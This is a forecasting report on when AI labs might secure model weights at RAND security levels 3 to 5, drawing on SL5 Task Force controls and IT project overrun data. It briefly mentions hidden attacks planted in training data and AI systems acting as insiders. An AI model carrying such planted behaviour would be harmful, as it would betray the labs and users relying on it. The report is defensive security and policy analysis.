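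The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of a lab's security unless the lab has faced many attempts. Suppose a lab has survived ten serious, independent attempts and would have noticed any theft. Its true risk per attempt could still be as high as 26%, because a lab with that risk has a 5% chance (0.74 to the tenth power) of surviving all ten. If the lab would notice only half of all thefts, the figure rises to about 52%. Dean's standard for a security level allows a risk of 5% per attempt. To show with the same confidence that it meets this standard, a lab would need a clean record over about 59 attempts, or about 119 if it would notice only half the thefts. No outsider knows how many OC3 attempts any lab has faced, so outsiders can't tell from the absence of a known theft whether a lab has reached SL3.

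### A range for the starting level

The best single estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 is just below SL3. At that level, a lab has most of the protection SL3 calls for, but at least one route, probably through insiders, is still open to an OC3 attacker. The percentages below are rounded judgements based on the evidence above.

| Company | SL2, with much of SL3 still to build | Just below SL3 | Full SL3 |
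|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Anthropic has the narrowest range because its own report and the outside reviews support nearly the same level. OpenAI's rating depends more on the reviews, and the Hacktron break-in makes SL2 somewhat more likely. Google DeepMind has the widest range because the evidence is older and more general. The table omits SL4 because its probability is very small for all three.

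More information would narrow these ranges, but not to a single level, because assessors could still disagree about whether to judge a lab by one attack or by a year of attacks. The evidence also comes from different times. Anthropic's latest detailed account covers July, before the Slack break-in and before the company delayed its next model partly to improve security.

A lab at SL2 that wants to reach SL4 must first build much of SL3. A lab just below SL3 may need to add only a few controls to reach it, though controlling trusted insiders is among the more disruptive changes. Either lab would then still have to make the whole step from SL3 to SL4.

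## What levels 4 and 5 require and how long planners expect them to take

A lab can reach SL3 mostly by applying known security practice thoroughly. SL4 and SL5 require it to change its hardware, its buildings and the way its researchers work, and it must start some of those changes years before it needs them.

In 2024, RAND listed measures for every level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers SL5 alone, adding draft requirements to a catalogue of controls that the US government already maintains. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre companies that began work in March 2025. The online edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has 43 controls in ten families. Eleven of the controls deal with networks and communications, and nine with suppliers. The draft covers only the work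 that a lab must plan years ahead, so a full SL5 programme would include much more.

### The work, by kind

The table gives the main measures that RAND adds at each level.

| Kind of work | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 100 with limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | Reliability checks like those for nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works with the system alone |
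| Outgoing data | Limits on some routes | Hardware limits on every connection, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Chips | Machines used only for weights and related secrets | Confidential computing, when available | Tamper-proof modules for models that serve customers |
| Network | A few centrally managed copies | Separate servers with a few very simple connections | Complete isolation, except for the modules |
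| Building | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route | No phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards and protection fit for top-secret material |
| Suppliers | Reputable hardware makers | Audited code in all hardware, approved software only | In-house products or extremely reliable sources |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 or more | A dedicated team also hunts for unknown flaws |
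| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The limits on people are already strict at SL3. The three groups total at most 170 people, while Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading lab worked with the weights in late 2024. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. At SL4 the security team also gains a veto over products and working practices, which may be as hard for a fast-growing company to accept as any technical control.

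An independent layer should hold even if every other layer fails. If an attacker had a 30% chance of breaking each layer, two layers would let through 9% of attacks, four layers 0.8%, and eight layers less than 0.01%. These figures assume the layers are independent. A single administrator who can switch off several of them would undo most of the benefit.

#### Limits on outgoing data

RAND's example limit for SL4 would allow an attacker to copy at most 5% of the model a year. At that rate, copying the whole model would take 20 years. Copying a compressed or partial version a tenth of the size would take two years, which is still longer than an OC4 operation. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research.

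A limit that low would severely restrict a public service. For a two-terabyte model, 5% is 100 gigabytes a year. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 800 tokens a second, enough for eight users receiving 100 tokens a second each. RAND lets a lab run several protected copies, each with its own limit, but a thief could then try to take a different part of the model from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought a lab could impose them without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would do severe harm and still fail to stop theft.

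SL5 relies on human review for much of the protection that the hardware limit provides at SL4. RAND expects data to leave the isolated network only rarely, on small storage devices, and after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. Without that review, the SL5 cap looks weaker than SL4's, because 50 gigabytes a month adds up to 60% of a one-terabyte model in a year.

#### Chips that keep the weights sealed

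Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the decrypted weights stay inside a sealed part of the hardware, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In 2024 the technology was not ready for production, and the versions on AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

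Thiergart and colleagues found similar gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial suppliers' security promises still excluded physical attacks. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several approved operations, none of which would leak them alone. Thiergart and colleagues describe two promising answers: a research design in which the chip checks the order of operations, and a rule that the chip may run only a small set of programs the lab has verified in advance.

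#### Isolated networks

The Task Force's design has two layers of isolation. A lab would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. The lab would have to test and sign every program before it ran in an enclave, so researchers could not write and run code there interactively. They could experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI systems could also run research experiments in confined environments.

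Each enclave has to fit in one building, and any large transfer between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training a single model across distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might still work if sites exchanged drives once a day. They leave open whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough to replace the drives. Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, a shorter period than the Task Force allows.

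Serving customers is a separate problem, since the Task Force's network has no publicly accessible systems. In 2024 RAND proposed a tamper-proof module, a device that would hold the weights and be unable to output them, but it knew of no working example. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a fuller design for running finished models at SL5, with one-way data links and communication rules that engineers check by mathematical proof. The design doesn't cover training, so a lab might protect a finished model at SL5 before it can do its research at that level.

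### Chips, buildings and staff take years

Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab must plan hardware purchases, secure buildings and organisational capabilities, including a vetted workforce, "years in advance". They don't give a number of months for any of these, but their target of being ready at some point in 2028 or 2029 would give a lab between 21 and 45 months from March 2026.

**Custom hardware.** An AI chip for an SL5 enclave needs an unforgeable identity, encrypted links to other chips, tamper protection, and the ability to block the host computer from accessing the chip's memory. The maker has to design these features in before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A lab that asks too late will probably have to wait for a later generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop, and they list the availability of suitable chips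 as an open question.

**Secure buildings.** The Task Force bases its building rules on those for the rooms where US intelligence staff handle their most secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with shielding against radio signals. Enclave equipment also needs shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Builders should include the shielding from the start where possible, which limits how quickly a lab could convert an ordinary data centre. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

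**Vetted staff.** Under the draft standard, only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A company cannot search government records as a state agency can, so it would rely on a long disclosure form, lawful private sources and interviews. Thiergart and colleagues call this the best approximation of government clearance a private company can manage, but they aren't sure it is good enough. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that labs depended on many foreign staff they could not replace. Nevo thinks better screening may require changes to employment law, in which case the lead time would depend partly on legislators.

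These three kinds of work can run side by side, but the lab needs all of them before it can finish. In this invented example, the order of the steps follows from the requirements, and the durations are only illustrative:

- Chips: agree the features (6 months) → design (18) → manufacture (9) = 33 months
- Building: choose and study a site (4) → build (20) → inspect (2) = 26 months
- Staff: write the rules (4) → vet people (8) → train them (3) = 15 months
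- Chips + building + staff → install, move the models in and test (6) → SL5 after 39 months

The longest chain of dependent tasks determines when the lab finishes. If the lab vets its staff in half the time, it still finishes after 39 months, because the staff would only wait longer for the chips. If it gets the chips ten months sooner, it finishes only seven months sooner, because the building would then be the last thing ready. Money spent on quick and visible improvements may therefore not bring the security date forward.

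Having several chains also makes delay more likely. If each of the three has an independent 80% chance of finishing by its planned date, the chance that all of them do is 51%. A lab with slack in the staff chain can absorb some delay there, but a plan in which all three chains finish at the same time has no slack.

A lab may be able to avoid the longest chain. Restricting chips to a small set of verified programs could solve part of the hardware problem without waiting for the chip maker, although it would not stop physical tampering. Nevo proposes checking whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted. SL4 probably involves shorter chains, because RAND does not require intelligence-grade rooms for it and asks for confidential computing only when it is available. But RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 rules for storing weights, so a lab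 that rents its computers might need its supplier to rebuild part of a data centre.

### How planners reached their estimates

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work needed to reach it might take years. Its list of measures avoided those that needed novel research, so most of the remaining work was development, construction and organisational change. RAND did not give a schedule, but it generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next. In that sequence, a lab at SL3 would order its SL5 building only after completing SL4. A lab that needs to climb several levels in a few years should instead start the slow parts of the higher levels early.

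The often-repeated figure of five years comes from a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish said RAND suggested that some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". At the time, RAND had published only a short interim report, and the chapters on security levels in its final report contain no such figure. Ladish also admitted not knowing enough to judge whether the figure was right. It is therefore at most a second-hand upper estimate for part of the work. Five years from the talk is early 2029, but that excludes any construction that has to wait for the research.

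Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, proposes a government-led sprint over the next two to three years. The White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as test attacks by intelligence agencies. For the buildings, the government would do a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

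Nevo does not say how much of the two to three years each stage would take. Fitting a study, a pilot and a full-scale data centre into that time would be very ambitious. The hardware goal is more modest. Nevo asks research programmes to bring new security technology to at least level 5 on the government's nine-point readiness scale, well short of a finished product. The pilot sites may be the most useful part for a lab that is running late, because Nevo suggests using them as emergency shelters for models found to be dangerous only after training.

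The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that the slow preparations are complete and a lab could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. For example, if the option is ready on 1 January 2029 and a lab decides to use it on 1 April, the lab might not reach SL5 until 1 October. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a slightly more ambitious range of three to six months for this last step.

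The target also seems to have become later, or at least looser. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, said the goal was to have the option within three years, so by about May 2028, and preferably sooner. Ten months later the draft standard allowed until the end of 2029, up to 19 months more. Thiergart had also said that the main infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years, so by May 2027 at the latest. These dates are goals, and the group itself is less hopeful about what will happen by default. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the current path SL5 will probably come after AI can automate AI research.

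None of these planners has published a list of steps with a duration for each, so outsiders cannot check which step determines the date or how much delay the plan allows for. The planners also want governments and labs to act, which gives them a reason to present SL5 as both difficult and achievable. Their dates may still be right, but a forecaster should treat them as estimates of what might happen if others accept the proposal.

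The planners' definitions of SL5 also differ somewhat. The Task Force includes protection against sabotage and requires labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models. Thiergart and colleagues say current methods cannot stop sophisticated attackers from getting these hidden attacks through, and that stopping them will take research breakthroughs. A lab might therefore meet RAND's SL5 standard for preventing theft of weights years before it meets the Task Force's version.

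### AI 2027's security forecast

Dean's April 2025 supplement to the AI 2027 scenario forecasts when a leading American lab would reach each level, which makes it more specific than the other estimates. Its test for each level is still a 95% chance of stopping a two-month theft attempt.

The 95% requirement is demanding, but the two-month period makes the defender's task easier, since RAND's OC4 and OC5 operations last a year or more. A lab that wanted only to stop a two-month theft of a two-terabyte model could allow almost a terabyte of data to leave each month, about 120 times RAND's example limit for SL4. On that measure, at least, Dean's higher levels would be easier to build than RAND's.

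Dean expected the leading labs to stay at SL2 through 2025 because giving many employees access to the weights helped them more than stricter security would have, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed the gap between free models and the best American ones. He expected that in 2026 the labs' models would begin to speed up AI research noticeably, a lead over China would become more valuable, and the labs would reach SL3, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres.

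In the scenario, China then steals the best American model in early 2027. The lab responds by building SL4 security, and the US government, which discovers the theft within a month, helps. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would get from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months. China, with its AI work already centralised, would reach SL5 in late 2027, a few months before the United States.

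Some of these judgements drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Dean reports a consensus that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and some consensus that this would take top-priority help and more than six months. Respondents also agreed strongly on a question about whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, which Dean took as a sign of how weak current security was. "More than six months" is only a minimum, so the result is as consistent with five years as with 12 months. People who attend such workshops may worry more about state hackers than other security professionals do.

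By December 2026 the early part of the forecast had held up fairly well. Outside reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so Dean was either right or slightly too optimistic. Dean also seems to have been right that labs would improve security in response to more capable models. OpenAI moved research on its Astra model to more isolated systems in August, and Anthropic later postponed training a model partly to improve its security.

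The 12-month estimate has not yet been tested. If it is right, a lab that reached SL3 at the start of 2027 would reach SL5 at the start of 2028, around the earliest date in the Task Force's range. But Dean's estimate depends on a top-priority government effort, prompted in the scenario partly by a known theft, whereas the steps OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 were company projects. Dean also assumes that AI systems with superhuman hacking skills will be available. These could help defenders find flaws and write secure software, but would do less to speed up construction or background checks. Twelve months is therefore best read as a fast case, and it would require much of the slow preparation to have started before the 12 months began.

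### Why research ideas are harder to protect

A lab could reach SL4 for its weights and still have the ideas behind them stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal what they call algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. An insight may be in source code, a document, a chat message or a researcher's memory, and a thief might learn it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

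The size of the weights helps protect them, but an idea can fit in a few lines. Dean's standard for protecting secrets is that a thief must get no more than one of the past month's ten most important kilobytes of research information. Even at the hourly limit in RAND's SL3 example, a kilobyte would leak in nine seconds. Dean says the two terabytes a month that a thief of weights might need is about a million times as much as one kilobyte, but it is two billion times as much.

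Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five levels of insight security around compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete idea. The lowest two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal secrecy categories, separate networks and controls on insiders. At the highest two levels, staff may have to work in isolated facilities and accept limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures may need government support and years of preparation, as SL5 does for weights.

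Cutting the number of people who know the secrets gives only limited protection. Dean expected about 2,000 employees at the leading lab to have broad access to recent insights through 2026, then about 200 during 2027 and 100 by the end of that year. Dean also assumed that 0.5% of such staff were spies or under foreign pressure in 2024, a rate based loosely on the Manhattan Project. If that rate applied to each person independently, a group of 200 would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised person, and a group of 100 would have a 39% chance. Better vetting could lower the rate, but a determined state would also focus its recruiting on the few people who still had access. Dean expected the lab to reach the highest level of protection for its secrets in 2028, after it had secured its weights.

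Compartmentalisation also slows research, because people can't build on ideas they aren't allowed to see. Thiergart argued that the extreme separation typical of secret US programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Dean thought automation would make separation more practical, since a lab would need fewer human researchers. But the AI systems that replaced them would hold the same ideas, and Thiergart warned that labs should treat such systems as a new kind of insider.

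## Forecasting from past projects, and the record of IT programmes

Most of the estimates for SL4 and SL5 start from the work needed on chips, buildings and staff. People who plan this way tend to finish late, even when they know their earlier plans ran late. A forecaster can correct for this by comparing how long similar projects took with how long their planners expected them to take.

### Why plans run late

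In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this tendency the planning fallacy. They argued that planners concentrate on their own project and neglect what happened to similar ones, an approach now known as the inside view. In a building project, a late delivery, a strike or unusual weather may each be unlikely and so easy to ignore, but the chance that at least one of them causes a delay may be substantial. Planners often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky warned that they usually add too little.

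The outside view ignores the details of a project and starts from how long similar projects usually take. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had done, the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this from the start but had not used it in the estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

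Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the same bias in 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. On average, the students who finished during the study had expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 1.64 times as long. Only 30% of the whole group met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for everything going as badly as possible. A lab's engineers may be no better at imagining a worst case, so their worst-case estimates are a poor substitute for data on past projects.

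The students' estimates were still useful, because those who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). Correcting a plan therefore makes more sense than discarding it.

### Flyvbjerg's method

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned the outside view into a practical procedure, reference-class forecasting. The UK Department for Transport adopted it in 2004 for the costs of large transport projects. Applied to time, it has five steps:

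1. Choose a reference class, a set of finished projects similar to the planned one. It needs enough projects for reliable statistics, but they must be truly comparable.
2. Divide each project's actual duration by the duration planned when the organisation decided to go ahead. This is the overrun ratio, so a project that took three years instead of two has a ratio of 1.5.
3. Sort the ratios to find what share of projects fell below each value.
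4. Choose an acceptable risk of finishing late.
5. Find the ratio that only that share of past projects exceeded, and multiply the plan by it. This multiplier is the uplift.

Flyvbjerg's data on the costs of 172 roads illustrate the last two steps. Half the roads cost at most 15% more than planned, and 80% cost at most 32% more. A government that plans a £100 million motorway and accepts an even chance of overspending should therefore budget £115 million. If it accepts only a 20% risk, it should budget £132 million. Rail projects overran more, so for the same two levels of risk a government should add 40% and 57% to the planned cost.

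*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method moves the planner's best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range of likely outcomes to match what happened there. The method does not predict what will go wrong.

Forecasting from past projects can also correct for dishonesty. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from "strategic misrepresentation", in which planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. Past overruns reflect both, so a forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a lab's security plan is naive or meant to reassure regulators. But the correction will be too small if the lab's plan is more misleading than the plans for those past projects were.

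For IT projects, Flyvbjerg could give only a range of cost uplifts, from 10% to 200%, with no underlying distribution. Researchers have since collected much more data.

### How far IT projects overrun

Forecasting the security date requires data on schedule overruns, but most of the research is about cost overruns. The two can differ greatly, even for the same set of projects.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the plans and outcomes of 1,471 projects, which cost $167 million each on average. Public agencies ran 92% of them. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by an average of 200% and its schedule by almost 70%. If these are simple averages over projects, the other five-sixths finished about 8% under budget on average, so most projects had no serious cost problem.

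The consultancy McKinsey worked with Oxford researchers on two larger analyses. *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* covers more than 5,400 projects. Those with initial budgets above $15 million ran 45% over budget but only 7% over schedule. *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, published about a decade later, covers more than 6,000 projects of all sizes that finished between 2001 and 2017. It gives average overruns of 75% for cost and 46% for time.

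A two-year plan would take just under 26 months with a 7% overrun and 35 months with a 46% overrun. The two figures may differ partly because the lower one covers only large projects. The later article also doesn't make clear whether its 46% is an average over all projects or only over those that missed their targets.

The most detailed study is *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government records and half from companies. The average project cost 1.8 times its budget, but the median ratio was 1.0, so overruns and underruns were about equally common. The study includes schedule data for only 962 projects.

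| Source | Projects | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471, mostly in US public agencies | 27% over on average | Almost 70% over in the worst sixth |
| McKinsey, earlier analysis | More than 5,400; averages for large ones | 45% over on average | 7% over on average |
| McKinsey, later analysis | More than 6,000, all sizes | 75% over on average | 46% over on average; 47% of projects on time |
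| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 5,392, public and private | 80% over on average; median on budget | Distribution of late projects, from 962 with data |

Oxford researchers took part in all four studies, and the datasets probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. The results of smaller studies vary widely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite several with average schedule overruns between 10% and 23%, and another covering 106 software projects at a single company, which took twice as long as planned on average.

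Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists, but it adds little on the size of delays. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 large business IT programmes at the Department of Defense. Fourteen had reported changes to their cost or schedule since January 2023, and 12 of those reported cost increases, with a median of $173.5 million. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives, the consultancy BCG found that companies expected more than two-thirds of their large technology programmes to miss their deadline, budget or planned scope. That figure measures only expectations, and it combines three kinds of failure.

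SL5 will probably take longer than SL4, so it matters whether longer projects overrun by a larger percentage. The studies disagree, and their figures are for cost rather than time. McKinsey's earlier analysis found that each extra year increased cost overruns by 15%, while *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector projects, puts the increase in average cost risk at 4.2 percentage points. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between short, medium and long projects. These findings give no strong reason to use a higher ratio for a four-year plan than for a two-year plan, though the same ratio would add twice as many months to the four-year plan.

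### What a fat tail does to an average

Suppose nine of ten projects cost exactly what their planners expected, and the tenth costs nine times its budget. The average ratio of actual to expected cost is 1.8 and the median is 1.0, the same figures Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. An 80% uplift based on the average would be far too large for nine of the projects and far too small for the tenth.

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that ratios of actual cost to budget above 2 follow a power law, a curve that falls slowly enough for enormous overruns to occur. According to the fitted curve, 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their budget cost more than four times their budget, and 5% cost more than twenty times. The largest ratio in the data came from a software job that was budgeted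 at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

A tail like this makes an average unreliable. The main curve has a finite average, but its variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite, so a single disaster can shift the average of even a large sample. The worst case in a sample ten times as large should be about six times as bad. Part of the extreme tail is so fat that it has no finite average, and the calculated average there would tend to keep rising as researchers added more projects.

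The tail for schedules is thinner. The power law starts at a ratio of 1.08, or 8% late. Beyond that point, the curve implies that 24% of projects take more than twice as long as planned and 5% more than four times as long. The average and the variance are both finite. One likely reason is that a company can spend 280 times its budget on a tiny job, but it would cancel a project before it took 280 times as long as planned, and the study left out cancelled projects.

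Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that cost tails are fat because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one problem can cause many more. They tested this by simulating 5,000 projects with 300 components each. About half of the components had no connections, while one had 75 and another had 25. In each run, one random component overran, and the overrun spread along the connections. The resulting project costs also followed a power law.

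This shows that chain reactions could cause the pattern, but not that they do. The power law began at about 29 times the planned cost in the simulation, but at twice the budget in the real data. The researchers had also built in a few very highly connected components. Still, the mechanism is plausible for an SL5 programme, in which late chips can delay the installation of everything that runs on them.

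Flyvbjerg's uplifts largely avoid the problem because they are based on percentiles rather than the average. The 80% uplift depends on how many projects exceeded a given ratio of cost to budget, so it is the same whether the worst project cost ten times its budget or 280 times.

### From a two-year plan to a date

Suppose a lab starts work on 1 January 2027 and plans to reach SL4 two years later, on 1 January 2029. The reference class is IT projects in general. The published studies do not list every project's schedule ratio, so this example combines two results. McKinsey's later analysis found that 47% of projects finished on time, which leaves 53% late. The power law from Flyvbjerg and colleagues then describes how late they were. For simplicity, the example assumes that every late project was at least 8% late, so for any ratio *x* above 1.08:

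share of projects with a ratio above *x* = 0.53 × (1.08 ÷ *x*)^2.3

For an 80% chance of finishing, the share above *x* has to be 20%. That gives a ratio of 1.65, which turns 24 months into 39.6 and puts the lab's 80% date in April 2030. For a 50% chance, the ratio is 1.11 and the date is in March 2029.

McKinsey also reports that more than 80% of public-sector projects finished late. The last column of the table uses 80%, on the assumption that late public projects follow the same curve.

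| Chance of having finished | All IT projects | Public-sector IT projects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | March 2029 (ratio 1.11) | August 2029 (1.32) |
| 80% | April 2030 (1.65) | December 2030 (1.97) |
| 90% | June 2031 (2.23) | May 2032 (2.67) |

The 50% date for all IT projects is less than three months after the planned date, but the 80% date is almost 16 months after it. The planned date is therefore nearly good enough for someone who needs only a best guess, but not for someone who would suffer badly from a late finish.

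If we assume that on-time projects finished exactly on schedule, the average overrun under this curve is 48%. That is close to McKinsey's 46%, which suggests that McKinsey's figure covers all projects, not just the late ones. The earlier figure of 7% for large projects does not fit the curve at all. An SL4 programme would almost certainly cost more than $15 million, so the real dates could be considerably earlier than those in the table.

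### The CHAOS figures

The best-known statistics on IT failure are also among the least reliable. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research company, published its CHAOS report, which put the average cost overrun at 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found that Standish had described the figure inconsistently, in one place as an overrun of 189% and in another as a total cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. In their sample of 50 web documents that quoted the result, half used the first meaning and half the second.

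The sample was also a problem, because Standish had asked executives "to share failure stories", which would skew it towards projects that went badly. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how Standish had selected its projects, the company replied that explaining this would be like giving away its business for free. Three surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found average overruns of 33% or 34%, and Standish's own figure fell to 43% in 2002.

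Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, told the software news site InfoQ that the drop from 189% in 1994 to 142% in 1996 had worried the company too, and that it held back the 1996 survey while it investigated. He attributed the drop to changes in software development in the mid-1990s. That could explain some of it, but does not resolve the objection about failure stories.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef criticised Standish more broadly for judging success by whether a project met its original estimates, and for penalising errors in only one direction. A company could therefore forecast poorly and still score well by padding every estimate. When Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, the results did not reflect how the projects had gone.

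The criticism rules out the most alarming number, but other evidence still shows that software projects often overrun. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60% to 80% of projects overran their planned effort, schedule or both, and that average overruns were typically 30% to 40%.

### Cancelled projects and smaller goals

A cancelled project has no completion date, so it is usually missing from the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded such projects and acknowledged that including them would make the record look worse. The thesis study has this flaw too, since its average left out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped counting.

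If 10% of projects like the lab's never finish, the date by which the lab has an 80% chance of finishing is the date by which 89% of the *finished* projects were done. In the example above, this raises the ratio from 1.65 to 2.13 and moves the 80% date from April 2030 to April 2031.

Cancellation also makes it harder to compare the public and private sectors. McKinsey notes that most private companies have procedures for stopping failing projects, while many public bodies do not. Companies' finished projects may therefore look better partly because the worst ones were cancelled. This matters for AI labs, which are private companies but cannot abandon a security programme without leaving the model exposed.

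A team can also meet its deadline by delivering less. McKinsey found that 47% of projects finished on time, but only one in 200 finished on time, within budget and with the planned benefits. A lab that left out SL4's limits on outgoing data could declare its programme complete on schedule without having reached SL4. Data on IT deadlines may therefore understate how long a lab will need to reach the full standard.

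Sometimes the goals grow instead. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one its planners first costed. If the lab needs the extra work to stop attackers who have improved since it made the plan, that work still delays the security date, even though managers may object that it is unfair to compare a better result with the original design.

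McKinsey reports that 59% of projects stayed within budget and 47% finished on time, but only one in 14 did both. If these figures describe the same projects, about 85% of those that finished on time went over budget, which would suggest that organisations often pay extra to meet deadlines. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that projects over budget typically run late as well. McKinsey's percentages may come from different subsets of its data. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, a cost ratio is a poor substitute for a schedule ratio.

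Official schedules can also hide delay. In its 2026 review of weapons programmes, GAO found that some of the most expensive were postponing their intermediate milestones. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) quotes a warning that programmes were nevertheless keeping their delivery dates fixed, which raised doubts about how realistic those dates were. The headline is misleading, because 12 years is the average time to deliver a capability, not the average delay. Forecasters therefore have reason to track the intermediate milestones, which may slip long before anyone changes the final date.

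### Which projects belong in the class?

Two careful forecasters can choose different reference classes and get different dates. In the worked example, using public-sector projects instead of all IT projects moved the 80% date by eight months. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice "both art and science" and says that finding good projects with valid data is the hardest part of the method.

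Kahneman and Tversky described a trade-off in choosing a class of past projects for comparison. A broad class contains many cases, but they may have little in common with the planned project, while a narrow class is more relevant but may have too few cases to show the full range of outcomes. They suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of total costs or times. Planners may underestimate the work on a new chip and a new payroll system for similar reasons, even though the amounts of work differ greatly.

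That makes IT projects a reasonable starting point for SL4, which involves a lot of software and network changes. They are less suitable for the secure buildings and custom chips that SL5 requires. A forecaster could use a separate reference class for each part and take the latest date, but would then have to add time for joining the parts together, which ratios for whole projects already include.

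The method is weakest for work that nobody knows how to do yet. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no comparable past cases to draw on. The parts of SL5 that still need research breakthroughs are closer to that case than to an ordinary IT project. But planners also use uniqueness as an excuse. *Overspend?* reports that projects were three times as likely to have extreme overruns when their staff described them as unique.

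After choosing a class, a forecaster may want to adjust the result because the lab has unusually good engineers or plenty of money. Planners of late projects made similar claims about their engineers. Two reports on using the method in practice advise caution. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) recommends adjusting only on strong evidence that the project really is better or worse than past ones. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that an adjustment without objective evidence may bring back the original optimism.

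### Does the method improve forecasts?

The best direct evidence comes from psychology experiments. In one of their later studies, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect their past experience of similar tasks with their new prediction, and those students' optimistic bias disappeared. In another, people who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of past experience but overestimated the time. An outsider who forecasts when a lab will finish its security work could likewise be too pessimistic.

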